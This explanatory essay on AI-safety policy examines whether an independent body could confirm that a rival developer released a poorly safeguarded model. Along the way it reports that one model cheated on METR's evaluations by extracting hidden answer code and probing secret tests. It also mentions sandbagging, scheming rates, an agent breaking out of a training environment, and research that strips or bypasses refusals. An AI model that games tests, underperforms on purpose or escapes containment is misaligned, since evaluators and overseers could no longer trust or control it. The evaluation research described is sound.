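# Independent confirmation that a rival AI developer released an inadequately safeguarded system

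## Who decides today that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Under both companies' safety policies, their own requirements depend partly on how well rivals protect comparable systems. A developer that believes a competitor has released a dangerous model with poor protections may then protect its own model less, or may find that a promise to wait no longer applies. Independent confirmation is the idea that someone outside the company should first establish whether the belief is true.

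The policy is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, limiting access, and securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without the developer's controls. The developer tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards.

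OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A High model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model could open a route that has no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

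OpenAI applied its threshold for Critical cyber capability in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Meanwhile, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to both by stopping one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It also added monitoring, which it estimated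 took roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

A competitor that skips such measures saves the money and weeks they require. It may also make other developers' measures less useful, since an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. The frameworks include clauses about rivals for these reasons. The *relaxation trigger* is the rival conduct that permits a developer, under its own framework, to lower its safeguards. A *confirmation step* would require the developer to wait until someone else, the *confirming body*, had found that this conduct had occurred. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's contains such a step.

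### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's trigger is in section 4.3, "Marginal risk", of the 15 April 2025 version of its framework. The rationale is that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, the baseline risk rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same capability area. A rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would therefore not justify weaker protections against hacking. OpenAI could also confirm the trigger and leave its safeguards unchanged.

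Any adjustment has to meet three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but how much protection it requires depends on the rival. Being more protective than a company with almost no safeguards is easy, so in the worst cases the main constraint has to be the first condition, which is OpenAI's own assessment. A useful side effect of the second condition is that OpenAI cannot properly use the clause in secret. OpenAI undertakes to share support for its claim that it remains the safer of the two, but not to publish the evidence on which it found the rival at fault. The comparison would be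 hard to make without some of that evidence.

OpenAI does not define "rigorously confirm", the phrase that sets its burden of proof. It lists no kinds of evidence, sets no required degree of confidence, and does not commit to testing the rival's model. What OpenAI must confirm also differs slightly between passages. Section 4.3 covers a rival that may "develop or release" such a system, and a system that has been developed but not released is much harder to see from outside. The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only release, and there OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk landscape "has actually changed". That requires more than proof of what the rival did, since the release of a poorly guarded model could change the risk landscape very little.

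A rival's conduct can also enter OpenAI's decisions in a second way, which gets less attention. Under section 4.2, when OpenAI's internal reviewers judge whether a launch's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. They are to base this on a review of outside models that have crossed the thresholds and on "any public evidence" of how those models are protected. Section 4.2 does not require rigorous confirmation or a public acknowledgment. OpenAI does not explain how far a high baseline can lower the bar for "sufficient". If a high baseline can lower it at all, a rival's weakly safeguarded release might make an OpenAI launch easier to approve without anyone invoking section 4.3, and a confirmation step attached only to 4.3 would not apply.

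### Who does the confirming at OpenAI

OpenAI decides, since the subject of the clause is "we". The framework's change log describes the trigger as a release of a system "we would assess" as High or Critical, so OpenAI also assesses the rival's system. The rest of the answer comes from the general decision rules in an appendix.

Under those rules, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and require reports, and the board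 may reverse a decision if necessary. This provides a check on the chief executive, but the directors belong to the same company, and the rules do not require them to review a relaxation of safeguards before it takes effect.

Under the framework, outsiders take part only when OpenAI invites them. OpenAI will have third parties test a model or its safeguards if it decides that a launch warrants this and if suitable testers are available. The advisory group "may opt" for independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. It could presumably seek an opinion on evidence about a rival, but it is not required to.

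This leaves the finding to the people responsible for the cost of the safeguards. They also understand those safeguards best and would have to defend the change in public, so there is some reason for the arrangement. The finding depends heavily on the staff who gather the evidence, and their status at OpenAI is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

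### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic reached a similar position in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its competitors from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

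Appendix A of the policy says when Anthropic will hold itself to more than its own plans. It has three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
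| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

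Neither of the promises to delay in Anthropic's appendix applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model and guards it badly. The first promise holds only while Anthropic is alone in the lead, and the second only if all its competitors are well protected. Anthropic does not claim a right in the appendix to drop a safeguard because a rival was careless, but a rival's carelessness can still release it from both promises. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but this is only a statement of intent.

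A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if either Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen in current ones. The appendix is therefore relevant now, but the filing does not establish which of the appendix's scenarios applies. The finding rests on the company's rate of progress, so it does not identify which model is, or will imminently be, highly capable. Whether either promise to delay applies also depends on facts about competitors,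 which the threshold does not cover. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, but that statement does not settle the question because it came three months before the threshold finding.

Insiders again make the decision, though with somewhat more checks. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's periodic risk reports and the plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must both explicitly approve the report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk other developers' systems already pose. If the risk across the industry is high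 and Anthropic relies even partly on this argument, it must also set out what it knows about how its capabilities and protections compare with those of relevant competitors.

An outsider may read that comparison. When a risk report covers highly capable models and the public version omits a good deal, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, the trust approves the choice, and Anthropic asks for a published commentary within 30 days. This is the closest either framework comes to an independent review of a claim about rivals, but it falls well short of confirmation because the reviewer sees Anthropic's account of the competitor and has no access to the competitor itself. The reviewer can disagree in public but cannot block anything, and Anthropic does not yet require the review to finish before the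 board and the trust have considered the report.

### What doubt does under each text

Suppose a rival releases a model that clearly crosses both companies' thresholds. Press reports suggest that its monitoring for misuse is weak. The rival denies this, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the reports are true.

OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm that the rival's safeguards are worse than its own, so under section 4.3 its requirements stay the same. Anthropic, in the same position, lacks strong evidence that the rival can make a good case for its safety, so the second scenario does not apply and Anthropic has not promised to delay.

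The two defaults can lead to different mistakes. OpenAI's rule risks a *missed violation*, in which a rival really crosses the trigger but nobody finds or confirms it. OpenAI would then continue to bear the burden of safeguards that the rival has skipped. Anthropic's rule can have the same consequences as a *false alarm*, a mistaken belief that a rival crossed the trigger, even if nobody holds that belief. If the rivals are all well protected but have not shown it, Anthropic may proceed as though they were not. The lead scenario is lopsided in a similar way. Clear evidence brings the promise into force, but the promise ends when Anthropic no longer *believes* it has a significant lead.

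Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment. This may understate the problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that others could cleanly verify or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If she is right, strong evidence about *every* relevant competitor will be rare, and the second scenario will seldom apply even when all of them are behaving well. Anthropic hopes developers will invest in demonstrations of safety that others can read, as it says it intends to do.

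OpenAI has the heavier burden of proof, but it can also give up more once it meets that burden. If it confirms that a rival has released an inadequately safeguarded system, it can weaken safeguards it already requires. At Anthropic, doubt about a rival's safeguards affects only a promise to go further than the company's own plans, and those plans stand whatever rivals do. For instance, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, with no exception for a careless competitor.

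Because of this difference, an outside check would work differently at the two companies. At OpenAI, a confirming body would take over a finding the company already has to make, and the safeguards would stay in place until the body made it. At Anthropic, a body that only certified a rival's bad behavior would change little, because Anthropic can be released from its promise without such a finding. The body would have to certify that competitors are well protected, which would make the promise binding, or Anthropic would have to rewrite the appendix so that the promise held unless the body found a rival's safeguards inadequate. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate, with voluntary review by auditors or standards bodies in the meantime.

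### The state of the clauses in late 2026

Both texts are easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides. If a confirmation step existed only in a developer's own framework, the developer could therefore remove it when it became inconvenient, using the same internal process that added it.

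OpenAI is already revising its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach, in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The Hugging Face breach and the first warnings about Astra followed over the summer, and on 18 August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI itself announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and that it intended to involve external organizations, but it did not mention the clause on rivals. In September it judged Astra under the existing framework, and at the end of that month it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier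 AI training*. It does not appear to have published a finished rewrite by early December, so the April 2025 wording is the one to use. Whether section 4.3 will survive is an open question.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer show it has enough safeguards before it passes each successive threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that cautious laboratories fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment. It had no common standard for judging whether its rivals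 were taking comparable care. The proposal would supply one, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that laboratories were keeping to it, or what would happen if one of them was not.

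## What exactly would a confirming body have to find?

To confirm that a rival released an inadequately safeguarded system, a body would have to establish up to four claims: that the rival released or deployed the system, that the system crosses a capability threshold, that its safeguards are not comparable to those of the developer that wants to relax its own, and that the world is at greater risk as a result. The body could be certain that the release took place and still know very little about how it affected the risk.

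In a hypothetical case, Developer B launches a model that is very good at troubleshooting laboratory biology. Developer A sells a similar model but checks the identity of anyone who wants detailed help with dangerous viruses, and it loses customers because of the checks. Developer A says that B's safeguards fall short and asks the confirming body to agree, so that it can drop the checks.

### The release and the threshold

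Whether B released the model is mostly a matter of fact. Once the body has decided what counts as a release, it could settle the question from B's announcement, its terms of access and a test account. Suppose B gave the model to 200 vetted companies in March and opened it to everyone in May. If A applies in April, the answer depends on whether a limited preview counts as a release. There is a good case that it doesn't, because vetting customers is itself a safeguard. A developer may also run a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't watch how they use the model or take it back. A finding would therefore have to name the model version and the form of access it covers.

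The threshold is harder to confirm. OpenAI counts a model as High in biology if it gives novices (people with only a basic relevant background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The most direct evidence would be a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for such work, some with the model and some with only the older tools. That takes a laboratory and a lot of time, so OpenAI starts with automated tests. It decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. Two competent bodies could therefore look at the same scores for B's model and disagree in good faith about whether it crossed the threshold.

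Low scores may mislead an outside body. OpenAI tests versions of its own models that almost never refuse, but the body may have access only to B's public version. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to answer. Even a low score from a model that never refuses wouldn't completely rule out the ability. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

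The body would also have to establish whose threshold applies. B's own safety framework might demand stronger safeguards only when a model can help an expert design a *new* pathogen, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical level. By that standard, B has done nothing wrong. Developer A's clause refers to A's threshold, so that threshold decides whether A may relax. But the body would then declare B's model inadequately safeguarded by a standard B never accepted, and a developer with low thresholds would find more violations among its rivals than one with high thresholds. Low thresholds would also bind the developer's own models sooner, which limits the incentive to set them low on purpose.

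### Comparable safeguards

How well B's refusals, monitoring and access limits each work is a factual question. The body can test refusals from outside but would need B's cooperation to learn much about the monitoring.

Whether two sets of safeguards are "comparable" is a judgement, because their ranking depends on which attacker the confirming body has in mind. Suppose skilled testers need two days to get dangerous answers from B's model and three weeks to get them from A's. B has no identity checks, but its monitors close suspicious accounts within an hour, while A's take a day. B's monitors would catch a novice who needs months of coaching, but an expert who is missing one step would get it and leave before the account is closed.

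The body could compare the two developers by measuring how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to get dangerous help from each developer's system before being shut out. This would replace much of the judgement with measurement, but someone would still have to choose what kind of attacker to consider and decide how big a gap between the developers is too big.

OpenAI's clause compares the rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has *committed to*, which may be better than the ones it is running. That would be unfair to the rival, so the body should compare the safeguards each developer actually has in place.

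The question is much easier for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because users can run it without monitors or identity checks and can train away its refusals. Hardly any safeguards on such a model could be comparable to those of a well-run hosted service, so the dispute would be almost entirely about whether the model is past the threshold.

### The risk to the world

To find that B's release raised the risk, the body has to compare the current risk with what it would have been if B had held back. Attacks would be the best evidence, but nobody wants to wait for them. Until then, the finding is a forecast that depends heavily on what attackers could already use without B's system.

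Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology followed the same pattern, attackers would have a freely available equal of B's model within months anyway, and most of the added risk would fall before then. AISI tests narrow skills separately from long attacks on simulated networks, and the gap is somewhat longer for the network attacks, so estimates of B's lead can differ depending on the kind of task tested.

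Suppose that developer C published the weights of a nearly equal model in January. B's launch in May would then have changed little, however bad its safeguards were. Developer A might be right to reply that C's release was the real trigger, but it would have to make its case again with C as the rival.

OpenAI's clause may not require this finding, since OpenAI writes there only that such a release "could" raise the baseline risk. The stricter promise in its public summary does require it, so a confirming body would have to know which of the two to apply.

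### What developer A must show about itself

Even if the body finds against B on every count, A must still meet conditions on its own conduct, and nothing B did can show that A meets them. Under a clause like OpenAI's, A must stay more protective than B and must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The body can more easily check whether A would stay more protective than B, because A holds half of the evidence and has every reason to share it. The body should attack A's model with the identity checks already removed. Those checks may account for most of A's advantage over B, so testing the current safeguards would show only that A is safer today.

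The body would also have to forecast the effect on overall risk. Developer A's argument that an attacker it turns away will simply go to B works only if B's model is about as useful as A's. If B's model is just over the threshold and A's is far beyond it, A could keep better safeguards than B and still create more danger than B did. A may also have more users, or a cheaper and more reliable service. The body would have to compare the two models' abilities as well as their safeguards, and estimate how many attackers would gain from having access to both.

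### How sure the body has to be

OpenAI doesn't say how much confidence "rigorously confirm" requires, and the choice can decide the case. Suppose the body has examined B and reached these estimates:

| Claim | Fact or judgement | Probability, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| B released the model | Fact | 99% |
| The model crosses A's threshold | Judgement based on test scores | 85% |
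| B's safeguards are not comparable to A's | Judgement based partly on measurements | 80% |
| The risk to the world has risen meaningfully | Forecast | 70% |

Each claim is much more likely than not, but multiplying their probabilities gives a 47% chance that all four are true, so A fails even if the standard is "more likely than not". If A doesn't have to prove the rise in risk, the chance is 67% and A passes. If the body uses B's threshold and gives the model only a 30% chance of crossing it, the chance that all four claims are true drops to 17%. If the standard is 90% for the whole finding, the body would need to be more than 97% sure of each claim, which is hard to reach for a forecast.

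The body would do better to publish its answer to each claim, with its confidence and the threshold it used, because a single verdict of "confirmed" or "not confirmed" would leave out these details.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI made part of this comparison in reverse. It wanted to publish the weights of gpt-oss, so it had to ask how much the release would add to what rivals had already put out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether attackers could train the model up to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

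*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

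The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the expert baseline of about 20%. An outsider who saw only the zero might have concluded that the model knew nothing. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI cared most about the comparison with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3. The hacking training achieved little. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the hacking tests, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

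OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival open model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

But OpenAI did not retrain those rival models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this led them to underestimate what the models could do at worst. For OpenAI's purpose, the error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. A confirming body that took the same shortcut could miss a violation, because a rival's open model might test below the threshold as released and cross it after a few weeks of hostile training. To rule this out, the body would have to attack the rival's model about as hard as OpenAI attacked its own.

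METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and published its account that October. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones. It corrected a test on laboratory protocols, added training data that resembled the test, showed how scores changed with more computation, stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and distinguished a model's refusals from its lack of ability. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

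The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR notes that OpenAI placed o3 below High even though it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If B's model also beat the baseline on three of the four, a confirming body couldn't tell whether it crossed OpenAI's threshold, or check that OpenAI was applying the same threshold to a rival as to itself.

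METR's review was limited in other ways. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. OpenAI had one reference to a confidential draft removed, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. The first results METR saw came from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether the criteria for High were valid, or what an actor with more resources could do with the weights, and METR did not assess whether the release was a good idea. The review was a useful check on how OpenAI measured capability, but it covered only part of one of the four claims.

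### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese rival Moonshot AI, has two release dates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October 2026 that the model was available immediately through its apps and programming interface, and that the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. The later date matters more for safeguards because, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out, a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread.

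Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the training data and practice tasks, and removed the material from both. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model receives the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

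K3.1 Pro may count as adequately safeguarded by Moonshot's own standard. The company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this comparison because it rests on an internal test.

Under a clause like OpenAI's, the answer is probably no if the model is past the threshold. Removing training data makes a model less capable, so it mainly affects whether the model is past the threshold, and 81% is still a high score. One way to reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity is to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Moonshot's test is good evidence that the model can exploit flaws but weaker evidence that it can discover them, because the model gets a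 hint.

If a body placed K3.1 Pro past the threshold, finding its safeguards inadequate would be fairly easy. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but that they could bypass its safeguards in nearly all cases.

Government testers had already assessed K3's capability and safeguards separately in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found K3 well below the best U.S. models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards switched off. On average, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest U.S. models. The institutes reported separately that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. A model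 can have weak safeguards and still not be capable enough to trigger the clause. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) gave more weight to K3's progress and suggested that the gap on some long tasks may be shrinking, though it too found the strongest closed models clearly ahead. None of these results settles much about K3.1 Pro, given how far its score rose.

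The rise in risk is the most doubtful claim. On Moonshot's test, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so an attacker would have lost little if K3.1 Pro had never appeared. But K3, at 33%, had outperformed June's leading open model in the government tests, and by early November, once Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights, two open models scored above 80%. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability in this way, without any one of them being a clear step up, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. A body that compared each release only with the one before might never find that the risk had risen. The same method would benefit Developer A, because its own relaxation could also look negligible next to another company's latest release.

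## Can an outside body see enough of a rival's system?

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it for as long as they like. But most of the strongest models are closed, which means customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, while the company keeps everything else private. If Developer B sells a closed model, what a confirming body can learn about it depends on the kind of access the body gets.

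| Access | The release | The capability threshold | The safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Usually enough | The developer's own claim | The developer's own claim |
| The public product | Confirms it | A lower bound | Refusals and sign-up checks |
| Downloadable weights | Confirms it | Strong evidence, if the body can afford to retrain the model | Refusals, and how easily an attacker can remove them |
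| A version with safeguards switched off | Adds nothing | Better evidence than the public version | How much ability the refusals hold back |
| Internal records | Unreleased models and internal use | Results the developer has not published | Monitoring and weight security |
| Staff interviews | Gaps in the records | How to read the internal results | Whether staff follow the written procedures |

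No amount of access to B can settle whether its release made the world riskier.

### Public documents and the public product

B's announcement and terms of access will normally prove the release. As evidence about the threshold and the safeguards, the body would have B's system card, which describes a new model's test results and protections, and perhaps a longer risk report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such material is valuable but insufficient. It rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

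In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a survey about staff's use of the model was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In an updated review, METR noted that the report also relied substantially on internal evidence that it only summarized. But a weak argument for safety doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. With only B's documents, a confirming body could conclude that B had failed to make its case, which might matter under Anthropic's appendix, but not that B's safeguards were worse than A's, which is what OpenAI's clause requires.

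METR saw more when it reviewed Anthropic's August report, because it had a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had much less basis for the second conclusion.

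With an ordinary customer account, the body can test what B's model is able to do and what it refuses. It can't see most of B's account monitoring. If a tester asks for dangerous help for a week and keeps the account, B's monitoring may have missed the requests, or B's staff may have noticed them and decided to keep watching. The tester also learns nothing about how B treats other users. Weight security is even harder to test from outside, because the direct test is to try to steal the weights, which is a crime without B's permission. B's internal use of its models may leave no public trace.

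To test the refusals properly, the outside body has to attack them, which B's terms of service may forbid. B could then close the body's account or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which are legal protections for good-faith testers who follow established practice.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published their results that August. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, and each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so they would not interrupt the tests.

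OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the operator's instructions over a user's. On one test of whether a model could be tricked into revealing a password, both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests for invented facts, which prevented some mistakes but made them less useful. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, meaning deceptive behavior in pursuit of a hidden aim.

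Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It judged o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini complied with misuse requests more often. So o4-mini looked fairly well protected in OpenAI's jailbreak tests but less so in Anthropic's misuse tests. A confirming body's choice of test could likewise decide whether B's safeguards looked comparable to A's.

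OpenAI did not attempt an exact comparison because it knew its own models better than Anthropic's and had different access to them. It also cautioned that human attackers had developed the prompts in one test against particular models, and that the other models given those prompts may have had different weaknesses. An automatic grader also made errors, and once OpenAI allowed for them in one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models were level with o3. Anthropic, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

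For a confirming body, the relaxed safeguards are a bigger limitation. Relaxing them made sense for this exercise because the companies wanted to know how the models themselves behaved. But a relaxation trigger depends on the protection a rival actually provides, including its filters and account monitoring, and the cross-tests did not measure that. Both companies had also agreed to take part, and neither was trying to show that the other's poor safeguards justified weakening its own.

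### Weights and versions without safeguards

If B publishes its weights, the body doesn't need B's permission to run the model, retrain it and try to get past its refusals, but it may lack the means. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its retraining of gpt-oss rather than repeat it because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the work took infrastructure and expertise that few organizations outside the major laboratories have. The body also can't use the published weights to learn about any stronger model that B has kept to itself.

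For a closed model, the nearest substitute is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. With it, the body can tell whether the model refuses a request or is unable to fulfil it. OpenAI gave versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards to organizations that tested it for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI also let several other organizations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can expose *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly because it detects that it is being tested.

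METR (2026) had both kinds of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it still couldn't measure the model's ability reliably. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

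| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The Decoder also notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, which makes estimates in that range unstable even for a model that does not cheat.

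Suppose A's capability threshold were a time horizon of 50 hours. A model from B that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold by the first method and above it by the other two. The body might then have to use other evidence, as METR did when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical for AI self-improvement under OpenAI's framework. METR based that conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Using those scores was reasonable with a developer that had volunteered for the evaluation, but a body investigating B would have more reason to doubt scores that B supplied in its own defense.

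### Internal records and staff interviews

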